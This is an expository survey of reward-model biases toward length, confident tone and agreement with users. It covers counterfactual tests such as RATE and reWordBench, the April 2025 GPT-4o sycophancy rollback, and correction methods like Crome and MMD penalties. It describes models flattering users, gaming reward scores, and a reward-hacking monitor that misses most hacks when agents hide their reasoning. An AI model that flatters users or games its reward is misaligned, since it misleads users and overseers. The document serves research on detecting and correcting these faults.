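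In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets and measured the correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt. They then trained policies on the scores with reinforcement learning.

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
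| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from sorting answers into 20-token bands and measuring how much the score rose within each band. On web questions, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The technical answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had less room to grow.

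People preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward models' scores tracked length closely. Noisy labels may explain part of this mismatch, since noise makes any feature look less predictive of people's choices. But when a reward model was confidently wrong about a training pair, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher, which suggests that it relied too much on length.

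Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. These policies beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while policies trained on the learned scores beat it in 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges' own possible preference for length cannot fully explain these results. The judges were language models, which may favour longer answers, but picking the longest of eight samples won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons, although its answers were longer on two of the datasets.

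### Why correlation cannot show reliance

A correlation depends on the test data as well as on the score. Suppose substance $S$ and length $L$ each have variance 1 and correlate at $\rho$, and the score is $r = S + bL$. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r, L) = \rho + b$$

A policy that pads its answers gains $b$ for each unit of length, but the developer sees only the sum. In the earlier example, where $\rho$ was 0.6, a score that measured substance perfectly and ignored length would still correlate with length at 0.6, which is within the range that Singhal and colleagues found. But if longer answers in the test data tend to be worse, with $\rho = -0.4$, a score with $b = 0.4$ shows no correlation with length, and a policy can still raise its score by padding.

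The policies' responses grew longer during training, which is better evidence that the score relies on length, although a policy that was adding substance would also write more. To separate $b$ from $\rho$, a developer has to change length while keeping substance fixed.

### Changing one feature at a time with RATE

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, ask how much the score would change on average if an answer gained a feature and stayed the same in every other way:

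$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big]$$

Here $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are a counterfactual pair, with and without the feature, and ATE is the average treatment effect. No dataset contains such pairs, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write them, for instance by telling it to make an answer longer but change nothing else.

When GPT-4o rewrites a text to change one feature, it also changes others. In one test, a film review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

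RATE avoids this error by rewriting the answer twice:

1. Label each answer as having the feature or lacking it.
2. Have the language model rewrite the answer to switch the feature.
3. Have it rewrite the result to switch the feature back.
4. Take the score of the rewrite that has the feature, subtract the score of the rewrite that lacks it, and average this difference over all answers.

RATE does not use the original review's score. When GPT-4o rewrote the film review again so that it started with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so RATE's estimate for this review is zero.

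To see why the errors cancel, let the score be $A(w) + B(\xi)$, where $w$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, and $\xi$ stands for incidental properties such as typos. The original has $w = 1$ and properties $\xi_0$, and the two rewrites have $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$. Then

$$\text{original} - \text{first rewrite} = A(1) - A(0) + B(\xi_0) - B(\xi_1)$$

$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = A(1) - A(0) + B(\xi_2) - B(\xi_1)$$

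The first difference includes the gap between the original author's writing habits and GPT-4o's. In the second, both texts reflect GPT-4o's habits, so the last two terms cancel on average.

RATE relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the feature and the side effects must contribute to the score additively, without interacting. If GPT-4o added headings when it lengthened an answer but not when it shortened one, RATE would attribute some of the effect of headings to length.

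Reber and colleagues tested RATE by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As the typos became more frequent, the estimates from the raw data and from single rewrites grew more negative, but RATE's stayed near zero, which was presumably the right answer. They then applied RATE to leading reward models of the time. The naive method, which compares the average scores of answers with and without a feature, gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment.

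In one example from Reber and colleagues, a short answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134, its longer rewrite 0.174, and the rewrite shortened again 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 with a single rewrite and 0.010 with RATE's double rewrite. Across the eight randomly chosen examples they print for length, the average effect is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite, so most of the apparent preference for length was a preference for GPT-4o's tidier writing.

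Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That could be true of the models they tested but not of the older ones that Singhal and colleagues trained. RATE measures the effect of length as GPT-4o adds it, and the score may respond differently to length added in other ways.

The method is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews, but there is no correct answer to check the rewrites against, so developers have to read a sample. Some features make no sense for some texts. For example, when GPT-4o was told to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

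### Length, confidence and agreement in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models, four of them near the top of a current leaderboard. For school mathematics problems, it compared an incorrect answer with a correct answer of ordinary length (about 170 words), then with a wordy version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases.

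The oldest model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the correct answer was of ordinary length, but usually picked it when it was wordy. Several of the newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. The wordy versions came from a single rewrite, so some of the gap may reflect changes other than length.

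A correlation with length can be misleading. Fein and colleagues class Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these newer models, among those that overcorrect, yet its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) on a broad test set. The two results come from different kinds of prompt, and the correlation may reflect better content in the longer answers.

Confidence is easier to test because a fixed phrase can change it without a rewriter. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged this way. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training on such a score would reward a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

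The sycophancy test added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. It used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion was clearly an error.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
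| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally, the middle column would be 0% and the last 100%. Sycophancy probably doesn't explain all of the DeBERTa model's results. The model switched from the right answer 40% of the time even when the user's suggestion was correct, so any change to the prompt may affect its choice. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of sycophancy, since it nearly always keeps the right answer when the user agrees with that answer but switches more than half the time when the user does not.

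### Changes that should make no difference

A developer can also change the text in ways that should not affect which answer is better, then check whether the reward model still ranks the answers the same way. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, a standard test that pairs a better answer with a worse one, and tested ten leading reward models on the changed pairs. The table gives the accuracy of one of these models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, on some of the changes.

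| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and both answers | 91% | 92% |
| Typing errors | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Final-answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the faulty one | 93% | 22% |

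The mathematics result exposes a flaw in RewardBench. The correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading, so a reward model can do well by recognising the format. Adding the comment "# bad" to both programs made no difference to this model, so the large drop in the last row comes from the comments' claims about the code. All ten models failed that last test, losing between 35 and 86 percentage points.

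The changes also altered the models' ranking. Among the seven that output a numerical score, the one that was originally most accurate no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes. One model's accuracy rose from 71% to 80% when Wu and colleagues appended a random Twitter handle to the text. That rise is as concerning as a fall, because the handle should not affect the model's judgments.

Most of these tests alter both answers in the same way, so they detect instability better than bias. A reward model that gave a bonus for every exclamation mark would pass a test that added one to each answer, but a policy could still exploit the bonus. To find it, a test must change only one answer or change the two in opposite ways, as in the last row. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so some of that drop may reflect changes in meaning.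 Training on rewritten answers reduced the losses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with the answer. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

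OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a modest shift in them can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher. At a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy divides the odds of the flattering answer by about 55 in the first case and multiplies them by about 7 in the second.

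Before release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, including tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because its metrics included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had started to use as a reward. If flattery raises ratings, it raises both the training reward and the test result.

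None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

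OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no measurements of what each change contributed. Other changes, such as those to memory, may also have contributed. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called any use of thumbs-up data risky in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

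Developers could have tested for this fault before training by scoring counterfactual pairs that differed only in flattery and checking whether the combined reward favored the flattering version.

### Warning signs during training

Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss faults that appear only once a policy starts to optimise the score, so developers also need to watch the training run. They can, for example, check the true quality of a sample of recent outputs and track its correlation with the score. If the correlation falls towards zero or below, that suggests the policy is gaining score without improving.

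The correlation estimate is noisy. With 100 checked outputs and a true correlation near zero, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.2, so a developer could easily miss a fall from 0.3 to 0.1. The correlation doesn't reveal padding added equally to every output, and it can fall when nothing is wrong. A human checker who likes flattery will make a flattering policy look better than it is. If a score never tracked the truth, like the formula in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, the correlation won't fall.

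Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "regret gap", the rise in the score minus the rise in true reward, with both on a common scale. It can reveal that the score is rising while quality stands still, even if the correlation looks normal. But they set the scale using the first tenth of training, assuming that score and true reward would move together then. Accuracy on 84 test questions had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, so their baseline for normal behaviour came from a stretch when training was failing.

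A sharp change in a listed feature is a simpler sign that needs no labels. In the same run, average length rose from 136 tokens near the start to about 250 in the second half of training. Such a change shows what the policy is doing more of, but not whether that makes the answers worse.

Warning signs can also fail because they share features with the score. Sahoo and Shenk designed a measure of how lawyerly an answer looked. It combined citations, jargon and length, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length. The score already rewarded length, so after training nearly every answer was close to the measure's maximum. Nearly all of these answers were wrong, but the measure could no longer be used to distinguish them from the good ones.

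Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network to flag reward hacking in records of what agents wrote and did while carrying out tasks on a computer. Running it costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much as asking a leading language model. It caught 83% of the hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest runs. When the agent's written reasoning was removed from the records, it caught only 9% at the same rate of false alarms, and a version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. A monitor like this will therefore miss many hacks if the agent does not write down its reasoning. The test may also overstate the network's accuracy. The agents had been told to hack, and a language model had then reworded their messages to hide this, so the network may have learned partly to recognise the rewording.

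Most of these methods find only the features that someone thought to look for. Comparing the score with the truth is an exception, but it can show only that something is wrong, not what. Fein and colleagues found that an answer's position among several options changed results by 2 to 28%, an effect they say nobody had studied in reward models before. RATE cannot estimate the effect of a feature that nobody has named, and a developer who finds no effect for length, formatting, confidence and agreement has ruled out only those four. Automated search for high-scoring bad answers can find others.

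## Causal correction through edited training examples

Tests with counterfactual pairs can show that a reward model favors length or confidence, but they don't correct it, and training on more ordinary comparisons may not either. Developers can instead write comparisons that ordinary data lack, changing either the quality of an answer or its style while keeping the other the same. A reward model that relies on length will get many of these pairs wrong, and training on them should weaken that reliance.

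### How Crome builds its training data

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues introduced one such method, Crome, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) and published an expanded version under the same title in 2026.

Crome starts from a causal graph. An answer $A$ to a question $Q$ has causal attributes $C(A)$, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes $SP(A)$, such as length and formatting. The spurious attributes may correlate with the question and with the causal attributes, but the graph has no arrow from them to the true reward $R^*$. It therefore assumes

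$$R^* \perp SP(A) \mid Q,\, C(A)$$

Srivastava and colleagues assume that, given the question and an answer's causal attributes, the answer's length and formatting carry no further information about its true value. They also assume that the link from causal attributes to true value would be the same with different labellers or writers, whereas the spurious correlations might change. The developer has to list only the causal attributes, not the spurious ones, which could be very numerous.

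For each question, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that matter and gives them weights that add up to 1. In one example, the question asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, and the attributes are accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). The model then lists five things that would raise or lower each attribute in an answer.

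The same model edits the answers, changing one attribute at a time. It is instructed to improve that attribute in the answer the labellers rejected, worsen it in the one they preferred, and leave everything else alone. Each edited answer forms a training pair with its original, and counts as the better of the two if it was upgraded and the worse if it was degraded. A further prompt is used to check that only the intended attribute changed, and this check rejected one of the ten edits in the global warming example.

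Crome also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so any difference in their accuracy no longer matters. If a reward model scores one higher, it is probably responding to something like length or layout.

| Kind of pair | Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade (accuracy) | Causes of global warming | Names greenhouse gases and their sources | Adds that the gases trap heat | Second is better |
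| Degradation (accuracy) | Causes of global warming | Explains that the gases trap heat | Claims that the gases "make the sky brighter" | First is better |
| Tie | How RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting devices, differ for a programmer | A detailed list of themes in a play from 1621 | A shorter list of the same themes | Tie |

The data now has about 21 times as many pairs as the original, and many of them would add nothing new to the reward model's training. Crome filters them with an ordinary reward model trained only on the original data. It keeps a pair only if this model's predicted probability differs from the label by more than 0.2, with a tie labeled 0.5. So it keeps an upgrade if the ordinary model gives the better answer less than an 80% chance of winning, and a tie if the model gives either answer more than a 70% chance. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size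 of the original.

The loss adds a term for ties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta)\; -\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, with the better answer first if there is one, and $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments. A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they are two points apart. (Both versions of the paper print the tie term with the opposite sign, which would push the scores apart. This is presumably a misprint.)

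The ordinary comparisons stay in the training set and still favour length, so the ties reduce the score's weight on length but don't eliminate it. In a least-squares version of the substance-and-length example, ties with as much total weight as the ordinary data would cut the score's weight on length from 0.37 to 0.16, and the policy would still gain more reward from padding than from substance.

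### Accuracy on benchmarks

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from three open language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and RRM, an earlier method that adds answers borrowed from other prompts. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs with the largest model, Gemma-2-9B. These reward models take two answers as input together and pick the better one.

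| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

The 2025 version reports gains of up to 5.4 points in average score, 13.2 in safety and 7.2 in reasoning. These figures come from a single run and are relative to RRM, which did worse on safety than the ordinary reward model. Averaged over three runs, the gains over RRM are 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1 points. The safety gain over the ordinary model is 9.7 points.

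The improvement was smaller for reward models that score each answer separately, the kind that reinforcement learning normally uses. With Gemma-2-9B, these models gained an average of 2.0 points over RRM, but their accuracy on hard chat fell by 3.3 points. With the two other language models, the average gain ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points across both designs.

Crome was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on held-out UltraFeedback data. This is expected if the correction worked, because spurious features still help predict the labels there.

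More direct evidence comes from 1,105 RewardBench items in which the correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome was correct on 83.1% of them, compared with 68.6% for RRM and 65.3% for the ordinary model. A reward model that simply scored shorter answers higher would also do well on these items, but unlike Crome, it would probably do badly on the rest of RewardBench.

Crome also did better on reWordBench, a test that changes answers in ways that should not matter. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the test because its creators had not released the data. In one run, Crome's accuracy averaged 9.1 points higher than RRM's and was higher on 21 of 23 changes. But about three-fifths of the average gain came from three changes that put a known jailbreak prompt in front of a harmful request. Most of the other gains were between 2 and 8 points. When the test appended each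 program to the competing program, Crome did 31 points worse than RRM.

### What the tied pairs contribute

Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version of Crome without ties. Its average gain over RRM on RewardBench was 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 for the full version. Almost all of the difference came from hard chat, where the version without ties scored 7.0 points below RRM and the full version 0.7 above it. The gains on safety and reasoning were about the same with and without ties. On reWordBench, the version without ties gained slightly more, 9.2 points against 8.1. Both versions of the paper state that every kind of tie improves on having none, which is inconsistent with these figures. Most of the improvement evidently came from the upgrades and degradations.

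Ties under an unrelated question might do little, because a reward model can satisfy all of them by rewarding length only when the answer is relevant. The 2026 version nearly concedes this when it explains that the ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points only in relevant answers. A policy that stays on topic could keep earning that reward.

Ties between relevant answers would close the loophole. In one variant, the editing model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping the rejected answer's style, and the two count as a tie under the original question. This variant had the largest gain on reWordBench, 12.5 points over RRM, but gained only 3.4 points on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues found on inspection that the rewritten content did not match perfectly. If the rewritten answer is still a little worse, the tie label trains the reward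 model to ignore a real difference.

### Optimising against the corrected score

Both versions of the paper test Crome with best-of-n sampling. Gemma-2-9B generated up to 32 answers to each of 2,985 prompts, each reward model chose one, and GPT-4 judged which of the chosen answers was better.

| Samples per prompt | Crome's pick wins | Ordinary model's pick wins | Tie | Crome's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
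| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, at every number of samples $n$. Its win rate rose with $n$ only because ties became rarer, as expected when two reward models choose from a larger set. The results against RRM look almost the same.

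Crome's advantage did grow with $n$ on WildGuardTest, which includes harmful requests. With two samples, 32.2% of Crome's picks complied with a harmful request, compared with 32.8% of the ordinary reward model's. With 32 samples, the figures were 39.4% and 42.1%. Srivastava and colleagues present this as an improvement in safety, and Crome's picks were safer than those of the other reward models. But drawing more samples made the chosen answers less safe under every reward model, and Crome only slowed the decline. Even 32 samples is a light search, reaching only about 2.5 nats from the reference policy.

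The 2025 version did not train a policy against the score. The 2026 version did so indirectly, using Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation. In each of three rounds, the policy generated four answers per prompt, the reward model chose the best and the worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy trained with Crome won 59.9% of comparisons after adjusting for length, compared with 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the ordinary reward model.

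Without the adjustment for length, the three policies had nearly equal win rates of 78.5%, 79.6% and 77.7%. The Crome policy's answers were only about 4% shorter than the ordinary policy's. Adjusting for length lowered the Crome policy's win rate by 18.6 points and the ordinary policy's by 25.3, so length probably still accounts for many of the Crome policy's wins. Neither version of the paper reports reinforcement learning directly on Crome's score or tracks true quality as optimisation continues, so nobody knows how far a policy could raise this score before its answers got worse.

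### What other methods must know in advance

RRM, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, requires only a record of which answer belongs to which prompt, whereas Crome requires knowledge of what makes an answer good. RRM pairs an answer with one from another prompt and labels the relevant one as better. In other pairs, both answers come from other prompts and are labeled a tie. Because the answers taken from other prompts vary in length and format, these features no longer predict which answer is labeled better.

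RRM needs no editing model, so it cannot pick up an editing model's mistakes. But it mainly teaches the reward model to recognise relevance and gives no new information about which of two relevant answers is more accurate. Srivastava and colleagues attribute Crome's advantage to its single-attribute edits. Giving RRM 50% more training data did not close the gap, as its average on RewardBench stayed at about 82.5%. Crome's edits are also fairly cheap, adding an estimated $120 to the $300 it cost to train RRM.

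Other methods start from a known spurious feature. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) targets only length. Its method assumes that an answer divides approximately into content and length, that an editor can change one without changing the other, and that a preference between two equally long answers reflects the quality of their content.

Kim and colleagues first look for pairs of answers whose ranking depends on length. Suppose a score equals substance plus half the length. Answer A has substance 1 and length 3, and answer B has substance 1.5 and length 1, so A wins by 2.5 to 2. If a language model shortens A to B's length without losing any content, A's score falls to 1.5 and B wins. Kim and colleagues generate several such variants for each pair and flag the pair as biased if more than half of the comparisons flip. They then train the reward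 model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to a version of A with the same length but worse content.

The new label in a flagged pair comes from the reward model's own preference at equal length, so the method is only as reliable as that preference. If B won at equal length because it sounded more confident, the correction for length would reinforce the preference for confidence. Kim and colleagues report that their method reduced length bias in the scores and led the policy to write more concise answers that focused more on content.

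ReCouPLe gets its causal knowledge from labellers, who explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* applies it to the behaviour of agents, where a reason might be "avoids collisions". A language model represents the reason as a direction in the same space as the agent's behaviour. If $e$ is a unit vector in that direction and $\phi$ represents the behaviour, the projection $\phi \cdot e$ measures how much of the behaviour relates to the reason. Training makes the score depend more on this part and less on the rest. Different tasks can share a reason, so what the reward model learns about collisions in one task carries over to another.

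The learned rewards were reportedly up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from other methods when the test data differed from the training data, and policies did up to twice as well on new tasks. The approach may be harder to apply to chatbot answers, because a labeller who liked an answer for its flattery is unlikely to say so and may sincerely call it "more helpful". That stated reason would then lead the reward model to favour whatever made the answer seem helpful, including the flattery.

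### When an edit changes more than it should

The argument for Crome is strongest if each edit changes one causal attribute and nothing else. For this ideal case, Srivastava and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights depends mainly on the number of causal attributes, and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones. This is because if both versions of an answer are equally long, length cannot explain why one is better, so a method that keeps the total size of the weights small gives length no weight.

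The theorem assumes that every attribute is either present or absent, that the reward is a simple polynomial, and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. It also covers training on edited pairs alone, whereas Crome also trains on ordinary comparisons. The 2026 version omits the theorem and acknowledges that edits often change spurious features too.

In the global warming example, the upgrades for accuracy, completeness and clarity all add nearly the same sentence, which explains that greenhouse gases trap heat, and all make the answer longer. All three passed the checking prompt, even though the three supposedly separate attributes and length had changed together.

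Some side effects of rewriting, such as the tidier prose that Reber and colleagues noticed, should cancel out in Crome. The rewrite is the better answer in an upgrade and the worse one in a degradation, so tidiness alone does not predict the label if upgrades and degradations are equally common. But side effects that reverse with the direction of the edit do not cancel out. If adding accuracy lengthens an answer and removing accuracy shortens it, the longer answer is better in both cases, so length still predicts the label.

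Srivastava and colleagues have two replies. First, they place edited pairs under unrelated questions and label them as ties, so that the reward model learns to ignore whatever the edit changed by accident. The loophole for relevant answers limits this approach. Second, they measured the side effects. They report that length differences cluster closer to zero in the edited pairs than in the original ones, which suggests that the global warming example is not typical. GPT-4.1 mini also rated the upgraded answers about as low for sycophancy as the originals. These checks are useful, but they cover two features that researchers already knew about, and Crome's main claimed advantage is that it should also work on features that nobody has named.

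### When the editing model shares the labellers' proxies

Even a perfect edit does harm if it changes the wrong attribute. Crome's causal attributes are the ones Gemini 2.0 Flash lists as important, and a language model trained on human preferences may have learned the same proxies as the reward model it is supposed to correct. UltraFeedback's labels add to the concern because they come from GPT-4's ratings rather than human ones.

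The prompts let the labellers' tastes directly influence the edited examples. When the editing model lists what would raise or lower an attribute, it is given both original answers, marked as accepted and rejected. In the global warming example, the accepted answer opens with "Sure, here is a table", and the model then lists an introductory sentence that acknowledges the question as an improvement to format. The upgraded version of the rejected answer therefore gains a stock opening line, and the reward model learns to prefer it. Yet the same paper cites polite openings as a spurious feature that reward models may wrongly favour. The list for conciseness is worse, since it includes leaving out essential details as an improvement.

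Srivastava and colleagues respond that Crome does more than copy the editing model. Used directly as a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% on RewardBench, while the reward model trained on its edits scored 87.9%. With a smaller editing model, Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 83.0% and 85.2%. The higher scores show that the reward model did more than copy, but they don't rule out that it inherited some of the editing model's biases, such as one toward stock openings.

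They also compared the attributes that the two editing models listed for 50 questions. On average, between 3.5 and 3.7 of the five attributes matched, depending on which language model counted the matches. But both editing models come from Google, and a shared proxy would make them agree as readily as a correct understanding of quality would.

Srivastava and colleagues tested how much Crome depends on its listed attributes by replacing them with five that are usually spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. The resulting model's average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.6 points lower than Crome's, so the choice of attributes matters. It was apparently still about two points above the ordinary reward model's, which suggests that part of Crome's gain does not depend on finding the right attributes. But the experiment used only crude alternatives, and a confident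 tone or a thorough-looking structure is much more likely than emoji to mislead a language model about quality.

Crome's accuracy also depends on the editing model. When Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 73.1% to 67.9% on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that both results still beat RRM, but the drop shows that a good part of the correction comes from the editing model's judgment. Developers can at least inspect that judgment, because the attributes and edits are in plain language. They could read a sample and remove entries such as the introductory sentence before training, though in Crome language models did the checking.

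## Causal correction through constraints and reweighting

Crome's correction is only as good as the language model that writes its edits. Other methods leave the answers unedited and change how the reward model learns from them. Some restrict what the score can depend on, and others change how much each piece of feedback counts, to account for users who rate only some answers.

### Making the score independent of a named feature

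A score is invariant to length if changing only the length of an answer never changes it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call this property counterfactual invariance. They consider pairs of answers that differ only in length too hard to write, so they instead require short and long answers to have the same distribution of scores, a weaker condition that can be checked on ordinary data.

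They measure departures from this condition with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of smooth functions of limited size. The MMD is thus the largest difference in averages that any of these functions can produce. Suppose every short answer scores 0 and every long one scores 1. With a standard choice of functions, the squared MMD is 0.79. If half the short answers score 0, half score 2, and every long answer scores 1, the averages are equal but the squared MMD is still 0.35. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

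Wang, Zhao and colleagues sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty for every pair of bins to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The same penalty works for any feature that a developer can name and measure.

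They acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. However, it is necessary only if quality and length are unrelated in the data. In the substance-and-length example they correlate at 0.6, so even a score that measured substance perfectly would violate the condition. The best score that satisfies it keeps the weight of 0.39 on noisy substance but changes the weight on length from 0.37 to −0.23. Its correlation with true value falls from 0.78 to 0.50, and a policy can now raise its score by cutting words. Fein and colleagues found this kind of overcorrection in several newer reward models.

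A weaker penalty can do better. Adding $\lambda$ times the squared covariance of score and length to the squared error gives length no weight in this example when $\lambda$ is about 1.6. A developer could not find the right $\lambda$ from the comparisons alone, and would have to change the length of some answers and see how the score responds.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. In the example, length is unrelated to measured substance among answers with the same true value, so requiring independence within such a group would give length a weight of exactly zero. Preferred and rejected answers are crude substitutes for groups of equal true value, but separating them should reduce the overcorrection.

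### What the penalty achieved

Wang, Zhao and colleagues first tested prompts in which users suggested an answer to a question. They added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the resulting reward scores, and drew 50 replies to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

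This measure can make a small improvement look large. If a policy had a 97% chance of using the phrase in each reply, independently of the others, it would use it in all 50 replies only about 22% of the time. The user's suggestion was also always correct, so the experiment tested for a stock phrase, not for agreement with errors.

In another experiment, the policy had to classify film, restaurant and shoe reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. Neither the conditional nor the unconditional penalty was better on every dataset. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty cut the bias associated with mentions of price from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy on those reviews from 71% to 99%. On film reviews that mentioned acting, it cut the bias from 20.9 to 7.7, but accuracy fell from 72% to 61%. The unconditional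 penalty raised accuracy on those film reviews to 86% but left a bias of 13.2.

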